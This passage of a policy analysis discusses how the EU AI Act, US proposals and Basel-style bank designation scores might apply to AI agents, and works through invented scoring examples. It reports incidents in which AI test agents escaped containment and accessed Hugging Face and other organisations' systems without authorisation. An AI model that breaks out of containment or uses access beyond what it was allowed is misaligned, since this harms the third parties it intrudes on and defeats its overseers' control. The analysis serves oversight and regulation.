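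OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models involved included Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only for research.

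On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and refusing a request for information can be enough to incur a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

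Both companies gave documents to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, before receiving a formal demand. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission says it asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any of them had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

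On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that nobody has released?

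The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act imposes its duties on "providers", who place models on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that these definitions make the duties depend on release and so leave a structural gap for models like OpenAI's prototype.

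Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached the real world, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not set out to test them there, so it is doubtful that an escape counts as a real-world test.

Other lawyers read the Act more broadly. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house. The law firm Weil, in *Are you a GPAI model provider*, considers internal models generally exempt, but only if they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run and that the duties apply throughout it.

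In the Commission's view, the duties could cover the testing of any model that a company later sells. They are harder to apply to a prototype that never goes on sale. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far.

For OpenAI's prototype, the narrow reading seems to follow the wording more closely, unless OpenAI was also using the model to provide a product or service. But the narrow reading leads to a bad result, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion it would have suffered from a model on sale, and a company could avoid the duties by not releasing its most dangerous models.

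The reporting duty is equally uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about that incident but filed no formal report on a later one, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

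Any rule that takes effect at release has the same weakness, and so does a rule based on customers or users, because an unreleased model has none. A company-based rule avoids the problem if it covers development and internal use. Illinois has moved toward this with a law that lists development among its triggers, but Huxiu points out that the core disclosure duties in both the California and Illinois laws still start at deployment. The laws reach earlier stages indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

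Courts may also fill the gap. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and other alleged cyberattacks. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about safety. The first allegation concerns development and testing, so it doesn't depend on whether OpenAI ever sold the models.

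### One upper tier or several steps

Article 55 has a single tier, so the same four duties apply to a model just above the compute threshold and to one trained with a hundred times as much compute. Under the code of practice, safety measures should be proportionate to the risks that a developer identifies, so the amount of work can still differ a great deal. But the developer makes the first judgment about how much is needed.

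Basel supervisors instead raise one duty, extra capital, in steps. This works for duties that vary by amount, such as €2 million or €20 million of insurance, or a week or three months of outside testing. Other duties are harder to divide. If a company logs only half of its agent's payments, the log can't be used to trace the other half, so it usually makes sense to require complete logs or none.

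Steps have a drawback too, because each boundary gives companies just below it a reason to stay there, as banks do by reducing their derivatives at year-end. A single tier has only one such boundary, but crossing it is much more expensive.

A regime could avoid some of this by giving each duty its own trigger. The pairings proposed below follow from the purpose of each duty. No legislature has adopted them as a set.

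| Duty | Indicator that should trigger it | Who is best placed to carry it out | Should it rise in steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Actual harm, or an escape from containment | Whichever firm discovers it | No |
| Action logs | Permission to take actions that are costly to undo | Software company and bank | No |
| Limits on permissions | Value of hard-to-undo actions that nobody approves | Bank | Yes |
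| Outside testing | Capability of the model; share of agent activity that depends on it | Developer and software company | Yes |
| Tested means of shutdown | Number and importance of customers that depend on the agent | All three | Partly |
| Financial cover | Most that the agents could lose before anyone stops them | Software company and bank | Yes |

### Reports and logs

Incident reports take little enough effort to require from almost everyone, and the incident itself can trigger the duty to report. Lawmakers could define a serious incident in specific terms, such as a loss to outsiders of €100,000 or any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. That definition would settle the doubt about severity that arose over RubyGems, and it would apply whether or not the model was on sale.

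Deciding who should report near misses is harder. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, found that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Many of the key events took place between 7 and 13 July, so if the law had required a report of every escape, a regulator could have known roughly six weeks earlier. But applying that rule to every company with an agent would bury officials in trivial reports, so it makes sense to limit near-miss reporting to developers of the most capable models, identified by compute or benchmarks.

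Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, which it could do only because it had kept logs. For agents in commercial use, logging should be required once an agent is permitted to take actions that are hard to undo. The invoice agent would therefore need a special log from its first day, but the legislation scanner that posts briefings to a dashboard would not.

This logging duty has to come before designation, because a regulator can't designate agents by the value of their unapproved payments unless someone has already recorded those payments. Logging also reduces privacy, because the bank's records would show whom its customers pay. A regulator could limit this by having firms keep the detailed logs themselves and report only totals unless there is an investigation.

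### Limits on what an agent may do

The invoice fraud got past the bank's limit because each payment was below €5,000. A €2 million cap on the night's total would have cut the loss from €30 million to €2 million. The duty to set such a cap is best based on the value of hard-to-undo actions the agent takes without approval, since the cap would limit that value. The requirements could rise in steps, so that an agent that pays out €50,000 a day might need only a daily cap, while one that pays out €50 million might also need a waiting period for new accounts and a second person's approval for large batches.

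The bank should carry this duty because it grants the permissions. But caps interrupt legitimate work. If many customers pay their suppliers on the last day of the month, the agent may reach its cap by noon, and staff will be tempted to raise the cap permanently or approve the remaining payments without checking them.

### Testing by outsiders

At least two conditions should trigger outside testing, because a model and a product can be dangerous for different reasons. Outsiders should test a very capable model before anyone gives it tools, even if the developer doesn't plan to release it. They should also test a mediocre model if a large share of agent activity depends on it.

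Testing the model alone isn't enough, and testing the product once may not be either. Gardhouse and colleagues describe Anthropic's experiments with an agent that ran a small vending business. The first version lost money, partly because staff talked it into steep discounts. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums are tiny, but good results in one workplace didn't carry over to another. For agents that move large amounts of money, a regulator could require tests with the customer's own permissions and instructions.

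The law also has to decide who sets the scope of a test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. Their 91-page analysis may be excellent on that week, but a company that chooses the period can exclude its earlier mistakes. A regulator should set, or at least approve, the scope for designated firms.

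Martino Lena argues that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public classification of these choices so that officials could compare them, while developers would remain free to make them.

### A means of shutdown that works

All three firms can stop the invoice agent. The developer can refuse to run the model, the software company can disable the payment tool, and the bank can cancel the agent's credentials. Cancelling credentials is probably the most dependable method in an emergency at one bank, because the bank doesn't need anyone else's cooperation. If a flaw affects 40 banks at once, the developer or the software company can act faster.

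Every firm with an agent that can take hard-to-undo actions should be able to stop it. The shutdown plan should be more elaborate when more customers, or more important ones, depend on the agent, because shutting down a widely used agent can itself do harm. If most banks relied on one model to pay invoices, switching it off would stop payments to thousands of businesses. The provider of a heavily used model should therefore have to rehearse the shutdown with its customers and show that they can fall back on staff or another model. A yearly rehearsal would delay some payments, but without one nobody would know whether the fallback works.

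### Financial cover

Financial cover means insurance or money set aside to compensate people whom an agent harms. It is the nearest equivalent to a bank's capital surcharge, though it pays for damage instead of making failure less likely. It may also prevent some harm, because a company that must insure against the largest loss its agents could cause has a reason to lower their limits.

That maximum should also be the trigger. In the bank example, a cap of €2 million a night would require €2 million of cover if staff reliably discovered a fraud by morning, and €6 million if they took three days. Tighter limits and faster detection would both reduce the cover required.

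Agents that share a fault are hard to insure. An insurer covering all 40 banks might expect one claim in a typical year and hold €2 million to pay it. If the same forged invoices worked at all 40, it would owe €80 million in one night. Regulators would have to make insurers add up their exposure to each underlying model, or the claims could bankrupt the insurer and leave the victims unpaid.

Blycha and colleagues discuss strict liability, under which a company would pay for harm by its agents even if it had not been careless. They warn that without practical ways to manage and insure the risk, strict liability would deter companies from using agents at all. That is a reason to introduce strict liability and insurance together. But doing so would not help a small software company whose insurer refused to quote a price, and mandatory insurance would amount to a ban for such a company.

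### Federal proposals in the United States

In August 2026 ARI reported that Congress was weighing many measures on frontier AI, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. It also reported that the Trump administration was already regularly preventing frontier releases, on unspecified criteria. Without specified criteria, a developer can't tell what would get its model approved, and outsiders can't judge whether officials treat companies alike.

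In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accepts a role for private assurers, companies that check AI developers, but only if the government approves them and keeps the power to act when they fail. It also wants Congress to leave state laws on frontier AI in force unless the federal law meets minimum conditions. Even then, ARI wants the federal law to override state laws only within a narrow function, such as testing models for catastrophic risk.

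A federal law that only required approval before release would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, which the company never meant to release. Officials stationed inside the company might have learned of the escapes in May. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed a similar arrangement for the EU, with safety teams inside frontier developers.

Rules for frontier developers would probably have less effect on the invoice agent. They might bind the developer if its model were advanced enough, but the software company and the bank decide on the agent's tools and limits. A law that made the developer liable for unintended payments might affect both indirectly, by leading the developer to impose conditions on them through its contracts.

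## How would the three designs classify the same AI agents?

The three designs would produce three different lists, and no agent in the example below is on all of them. The five agents are invented, and their figures were chosen to make the designs disagree, so the example shows how the designs can disagree but not how often they would.

### Five invented agents

| Agent | EU users (million) | Unattended hours (million a month) | Irreversible actions (million a month) | Dependent EU businesses | Training compute (10^25 FLOP) |
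|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: consumer assistant | 60 | 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 3 |
| B: enterprise coding agent | 2 | 40 | 20 | 12,000 | 11.5 |
| C: developer's internal research fleet | 0 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| D: payments agent on a small general-purpose model | 18 | 8 | 50 | 6,000 | 0.4 |
| E: single-purpose trading agent | 0 | 2 | 15 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | 80 | 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 50 |

Irreversible actions are hard or impossible to undo, such as payments. All the dependent businesses are registered users. The compute figure is for the agent's underlying model. The research fleet works only inside the company that developed its model, so it has no customers.

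### The Basel-style score

As with banks, each agent's score is its average share of the totals, with equal weights. For the payments agent, the five shares are:

- EU users: 18 ÷ 80 = 2,250 bp
- unattended hours: 8 ÷ 100 = 800 bp
- irreversible actions: 50 ÷ 100 = 5,000 bp
- dependent businesses: 6,000 ÷ 20,000 = 3,000 bp
- training compute: 0.4 ÷ 50 = 80 bp

Its total score is (2,250 + 800 + 5,000 + 3,000 + 80) ÷ 5 = 2,226 bp. The same calculation for all five agents gives:

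| Agent | Users | Hours | Actions | Businesses | Compute | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: consumer assistant | 7,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 600 | 2,020 |
| B: coding agent | 250 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,300 | 2,910 |
| C: research fleet | 0 | 4,500 | 500 | 0 | 7,000 | 2,400 |
| D: payments agent | 2,250 | 800 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 80 | 2,226 |
| E: trading agent | 0 | 200 | 1,500 | 500 | 20 | 444 |

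At an illustrative cut-off of 2,100 basis points, a regulator would designate the coding agent, the research fleet and the payments agent. The consumer assistant would fall just below the cut-off because, although it has three quarters of all users, it has no more than a tenth of the total on any other measure.

The classification depends heavily on the cut-off. Five agents always average 2,000 bp, so the 2,100 bp cut-off is slightly above average, whereas Basel's 130 bp cut-off is slightly below the average for 75 banks. A cut-off in the same proportion to the average as Basel's would be 1,950 bp, which would put the assistant on the list too.

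### The user threshold and the compute threshold

A threshold of 45 million EU users, borrowed from the Digital Services Act, covers only the consumer assistant. Under the Act itself, the assistant would also have to be a platform or a search engine, as ChatGPT is. The threshold would have to fall to 18 million to include the payments agent and to 2 million to include the coding agent. No user threshold could include the research fleet or the trading agent, because they have no users.

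The models behind the assistant and the coding agent were both trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Act presumes that they have high-impact capabilities. The research fleet's model used by far the most compute, but the presumption applies to it only if the Act covers internal use, which lawyers dispute.

The payments agent's model was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold, so it would be covered only if the Commission decided to designate it under Annex XIII. The Annex presumes that a model has high market impact once it has 10,000 business users. The agent has only 6,000, but users of other products built on the same model also count, so another 4,000 business customers for those products would trigger the presumption. The Commission could also point to the agent's autonomy and its access to a payment system. The trading agent is outside these rules because its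 model does only one thing and so is not general-purpose.

| Agent | Score of at least 2,100 bp | At least 45 million EU users | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: consumer assistant | No | Yes | Presumed |
| B: coding agent | Yes | No | Presumed |
| C: research fleet | Yes | No | Presumed if internal use is covered |
| D: payments agent | Yes | No | Only by an Annex XIII decision |
| E: trading agent | No | No | Not general-purpose |

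The payments agent makes half of all the irreversible actions, yet neither numerical threshold covers it.

The compute result also depends on the threshold and on how developers count compute. At 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that Erben and colleagues recommend, the assistant would drop out and the coding agent, at 1.15 × 10^26, would stay in. If the coding agent's developer had used 14% of that compute to generate synthetic data and excluded it from the count, as Erben and colleagues suggest, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25 and the coding agent would also drop out.

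### How much the score depends on its indicators

Training compute is the most questionable of the five indicators because it describes a model rather than what an agent does. Without compute, the score is the average of the other four shares. The assistant then scores (7,500 + 500 + 1,000 + 500) ÷ 4 = 2,375 bp, which puts it on the list. The research fleet's score falls to (0 + 4,500 + 500 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1,250 bp, which takes it off.

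Dropping any of the other indicators instead gives these scores, rounded to the nearest basis point:

| Indicator dropped | A: assistant | B: coding | C: research | D: payments | E: trading | Designated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,020 | 2,910 | 2,400 | 2,226 | 444 | B, C, D |
| Users | 650 | 3,575 | 3,000 | 2,220 | 555 | B, C, D |
| Hours | 2,400 | 2,638 | 1,875 | 2,583 | 505 | A, B, D |
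| Actions | 2,275 | 3,138 | 2,875 | 1,533 | 180 | A, B, C |
| Businesses | 2,400 | 2,138 | 3,000 | 2,033 | 430 | A, B, C |
| Compute | 2,375 | 3,063 | 1,250 | 2,763 | 550 | A, B, D |

Only the coding agent is on every list, because it scores fairly high on several indicators. The assistant, the research fleet and the payments agent each rely on one or two indicators for their place. Omitting an indicator changes the list in four of the five cases, so the choice of indicators determines which of these three agents are listed, and a regulator should expect their providers to lobby over it.

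Removing compute from the score would exclude the research fleet, which is the agent most like the OpenAI prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in. That is a reason to keep compute, but it is an indirect way to include the fleet. A regulator worried about escapes from internal testing could write a rule for internal testing instead of giving compute a fifth of the weight in a score for commercial agents.

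The list depends less on the spread of the indicators. Dividing each indicator by its spread, as Benoit and colleagues recommended for banks, moves the payments agent above the research fleet, but the same three agents stay at the top.

Splitting a product has a larger effect. Suppose the coding agent's seller split it into two products that both used the original model, each with half the users, hours, actions and customers. Each would score 1,599 bp, and neither would be designated. A score for agents would therefore have to cover whole companies, as the Basel score does.

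### What a relative score misses

If every quantity in the example doubled, the payments agent would make 100 million of the 200 million irreversible actions a month, so its share would still be 5,000 bp. The other shares and the list would also stay the same. A faulty update could then do about twice as much damage, but the scores would not change.

Growth changes an agent's classification under fixed thresholds, though not immediately. After one doubling, the assistant is still the only agent above 45 million users, and the payments agent's model is still below 10^25 FLOP. The payments agent now has 12,000 business users, however, which is enough for the presumption in Annex XIII. When its figures reach slightly more than two and a half times their original level, it exceeds both the user and compute thresholds.

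A relative score can also fall because a competitor arrives. Suppose a sixth agent enters the original market with 40 million EU users, 25 million unattended hours, 35 million irreversible actions, 9,000 dependent businesses and 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It scores 2,241 bp, second to the coding agent's 2,249. The payments agent falls from 2,226 to 1,598 bp and leaves the list, although it makes as many payments as before. Part of the fall occurs because the average score is lower with six agents than with five. But the payments agent would stay off the list even if the regulator lowered the cut-off in proportion, to 1,750 bp.

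This can be the right result for a bank, since a new competitor gives customers somewhere else to go. It makes less sense for a payments agent. If a flaw makes the agent pay the wrong people, having a competitor to switch to doesn't recover the money.

### An absolute floor

An absolute floor is a fixed amount of activity that leads to designation regardless of the rest of the industry's activity. One way to add it is to calculate a second score that always uses the original totals (80 million users, 100 million hours and so on) and designate any agent that reaches 2,100 bp on either score.

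Scoring against fixed totals solves both problems. If every quantity doubles, so does every score, to 4,040 bp for the assistant, 5,820 for the coding agent, 4,800 for the research fleet, 4,452 for the payments agent and 888 for the trading agent, and the assistant joins the list. When the sixth agent arrives, the payments agent keeps its score of 2,226 bp and stays designated. Providers also gain some certainty, because each one's score depends only on its own figures.

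American bank supervisors already combine the two kinds of score. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the system, describes how. A large American bank first calculates a relative score, much like Basel's, to determine whether it is a G-SIB. If it is, the bank calculates a second score by multiplying its own figures by fixed coefficients, which the Fed derived mainly from worldwide totals for 2012 and 2013. This score also replaces substitutability with a measure of the bank's reliance on short-term funding. Each score produces a surcharge, and the larger one applies.

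Fixed coefficients go out of date. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the fixed scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18% in total, while their relative scores fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve thinks that part of this gap reflects growth in the economy and the financial system, not greater risk. It proposed dividing most of the coefficients by 1.2 and then lowering them each year in line with average nominal GDP growth over three years. It would not raise them in a prolonged recession, because that would increase capital requirements when banks could least afford it.

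Banks have complained about this problem for years. Two of their lobby groups, BPI and Financial Services Forum (2026), call the existing rule methodologically flawed, partly because the Fed never updated the coefficients to reflect more than a decade of growth. Updating them is also contentious. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, an analysis on Risk.net, calculates that indexing to GDP from 2015 would have lowered the coefficients by 39.4% by 2025, and calls this part of the reform even more deregulatory than the one-off cut.

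According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, the Fed was preparing to finalise the new rules at the start of December 2026. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six American banks face higher surcharges under the US method than under the Basel method.

The drawback of a floor would appear much sooner with agents. The assistant would need to grow by only 4% to reach 2,100 bp on the fixed score. Even the trading agent, the smallest of the five, would reach it after growing to 4.7 times its size. If its figures doubled every year, all five agents would be designated in less than two and a half years. They might all deserve it by then, but the regulator would no longer be singling out a few.

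The floor's effect therefore depends on its index. The Fed defends its proposal by calling systemic risk "inherently a relative concept", but it means relative to the whole economy, while the Basel score is relative to other banks. If nominal GDP grows by 5% while every agent doubles in size, a floor indexed to GDP still lets the payments agent's score rise to 4,240 bp. If the regulator indexed the floor to the growth of the agent industry instead, the score would stay at 2,226 bp, and the floor would not capture the agents' growth.

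### An either-or trigger

The assistant has 75% of the users but misses the cut-off because the score averages this with four much lower shares. An either-or trigger deals with this by designating any agent that crosses at least one of several fixed thresholds. For illustration, these might be:

- 45 million EU users
- 30 million unattended hours a month
- 40 million irreversible actions a month
- 10,000 dependent EU businesses

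The assistant qualifies by its number of users, the research fleet by its hours and the payments agent by its number of actions. The coding agent qualifies by both its hours and its number of business customers. Only the trading agent does not qualify. Compute isn't one of the thresholds, so the classification of the assistant and the research fleet no longer depends on whether the score includes it.

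American bank rules include a trigger of this kind below the G-SIB level. The Federal Reserve applies its second-strictest set of capital standards to a bank with at least $700 billion of assets or at least $75 billion of cross-border activity. A bank with $150 billion of assets can face the same standards as one five times its size if it does enough business across borders. The rules apply only to banks with at least $100 billion of assets, which exempts smaller banks whatever their cross-border activity. A similar minimum size for agent providers would exempt start-ups, even one whose agent moved a great deal of money.

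The trigger designates four of the five agents instead of three, and some of those designations would be mistakes. An agent that spent 35 million hours a month reading public documents would qualify even if it never changed a record. The regulator could avoid this by counting only hours in which an agent had permission to take irreversible actions, but that would make the rule harder to check.

Providers can also try to stay below each threshold. The payments agent's seller would need to relabel just over 10 million of its 50 million actions as "pending" to fall below the threshold. The sixth agent stays below all four thresholds without manipulation, even though its score is almost the highest in the market. An either-or trigger therefore works better alongside the score than in place of it, because the score can identify an agent that is large on every measure without being extreme on any.

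Because the thresholds are fixed amounts, regulators must keep them up to date, as with the floor. In banking, for example, a bank with more than €200 billion of exposures must currently publish its indicators. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, reports that raising this threshold to €350 billion would cut the number of banks that report from outside the main Basel sample by 60%. The 75% increase in the threshold would be close to the 69% growth in the main sample's exposures between 2013 and 2024. According to EconoTimes, the Fed is also considering indexing its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. That interval might suit banks, but an agent that doubled its activity each year would be 32 times as active by the first adjustment.

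### A bounded override

The trading agent is not designated under the score, the floor or the either-or trigger, possibly because of a flaw in the indicators, which count irreversible actions but not their value. Suppose each of its 15 million monthly trades is worth €20,000, while the assistant's 10 million irreversible actions are purchases averaging €30. The trading agent then moves €300 billion a month and the assistant €300 million. That is a thousand times as much money, but the trading agent's score for actions is only one and a half times as high.

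A regulator that noticed this could change the indicator, but changing a published formula can take years. An override would let officials act sooner, and limiting it would reassure providers that officials can't ignore the score whenever they like.

Officials could be allowed to reclassify only agents that score close to the cut-off. If the limit were 10% either side of 2,100 bp, or 1,890 to 2,310 bp, they could add the assistant or remove the payments agent. They couldn't reclassify the coding agent, the research fleet or the trading agent, which scores only 444 bp. This kind of limit helps with close calls, but it doesn't help when an indicator is so wrong that it leaves an important agent far below the cut-off.

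Limiting the grounds for an override works better in that case. The Basel Committee sets no maximum distance from the cut-off for an override, but it accepts only verifiable evidence of the damage a bank's failure would do. A regulator of agents could copy this condition and add a time limit. It might designate any agent for one year on written evidence of its impact, such as the trading agent's €300 billion. The designation would then lapse unless the regulator had corrected the indicator.

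The override would make designation somewhat less predictable for the provider and lead to more lawsuits against the regulator. The trading agent's provider could calculate its score, see that it was far below the cut-off and still be designated. It could then challenge the evidence in court, as MetLife did. A one-year limit might make this worse, since a court could take longer than that to decide. If officials used the override often, providers would reasonably suspect that the score no longer mattered much.

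Officials might prefer never to use the power to add agents to the list, because using it invites criticism that they can usually avoid by doing nothing. To counter this, the law could require the regulator to publish, with each list, the most important agents it considered adding but left out, and its reasons.

### When would an agent launched in March 2027 be bound?

Suppose a company launches an agent on 1 March 2027 that is immediately popular enough to qualify under any of the three designs. The designs would start to bind its provider, or the developer of its model, at very different times.

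| Calendar | Steps | First bound | Time after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | Figures from 31 December 2027; list in November 2028 | 1 January 2030 | 34 months |
| Digital Services Act, at its fastest | Users counted from March to August 2027; designation in September | January 2028 | 10 months |
| Digital Services Act, at the pace of the ChatGPT case | Same count; designation in July 2028 | November 2028 | 20 months |
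| AI Act, compute presumption | Notification within two weeks of meeting the condition | March 2027 or earlier | None |
| AI Act, Annex XIII decision | No deadline | Unknown | Unknown |

The Basel date follows the schedule in the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), under which higher capital requirements take effect in January, fourteen months after each November list. If the agent's activity doubled every year, that activity would be about seven times its original size by the time the rules applied to its provider.

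The provider's accounting year can change the date it becomes bound by a full year. The Financial Stability Board notes that Japanese and Indian banks report figures from the following 31 March instead of 31 December. If an agent regulator copied this, a Japanese provider's figures for 31 March 2027 would count towards the list published in November 2027, and it would be bound from 1 January 2029. A German competitor that launched an identical agent on the same day would have another year. Indicators based on yearly totals would reduce the difference, since the Japanese provider's figures would cover only one month of activity.

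Of the 34 months, ten pass before the end of the year, collecting and checking the figures takes almost eleven, and the bank has the remaining thirteen to prepare. Banks need that time because raising billions of euros in capital is slow. An agent's provider doesn't need thirteen months to set a daily payment limit, although it might need several to arrange outside testing. The first two periods are also longer than necessary for a company that logs every action automatically.

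The Digital Services Act is quicker, but its six-month average delays designation. Even if the assistant had 60 million users on its first day, the European Commission would have no full average until the end of August. The Commission then gives designated services four months to comply. The slower estimate adds the roughly ten months that ChatGPT waited for its designation. A second chatbot might not wait as long, but a new kind of agent could again raise the question of which legal category applies.

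The compute presumption can apply before launch. A developer that expected to exceed 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would have had to notify the Commission before the agent went on sale. The presumption binds only the model's developer, however. If the payments agent's seller had bought access to a large model, that model's developer would be bound from the start, but nobody would have to limit the agent's payments.

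The AI Act gives no date by which the payments agent, which uses a small model, would be bound. The Commission would first have to notice the agent, gather evidence on the Annex XIII criteria and reach a decision, and the Act sets no deadline for any of these steps. None of the three designs would ever bind the trading agent unless a regulator used an override or changed the indicators.
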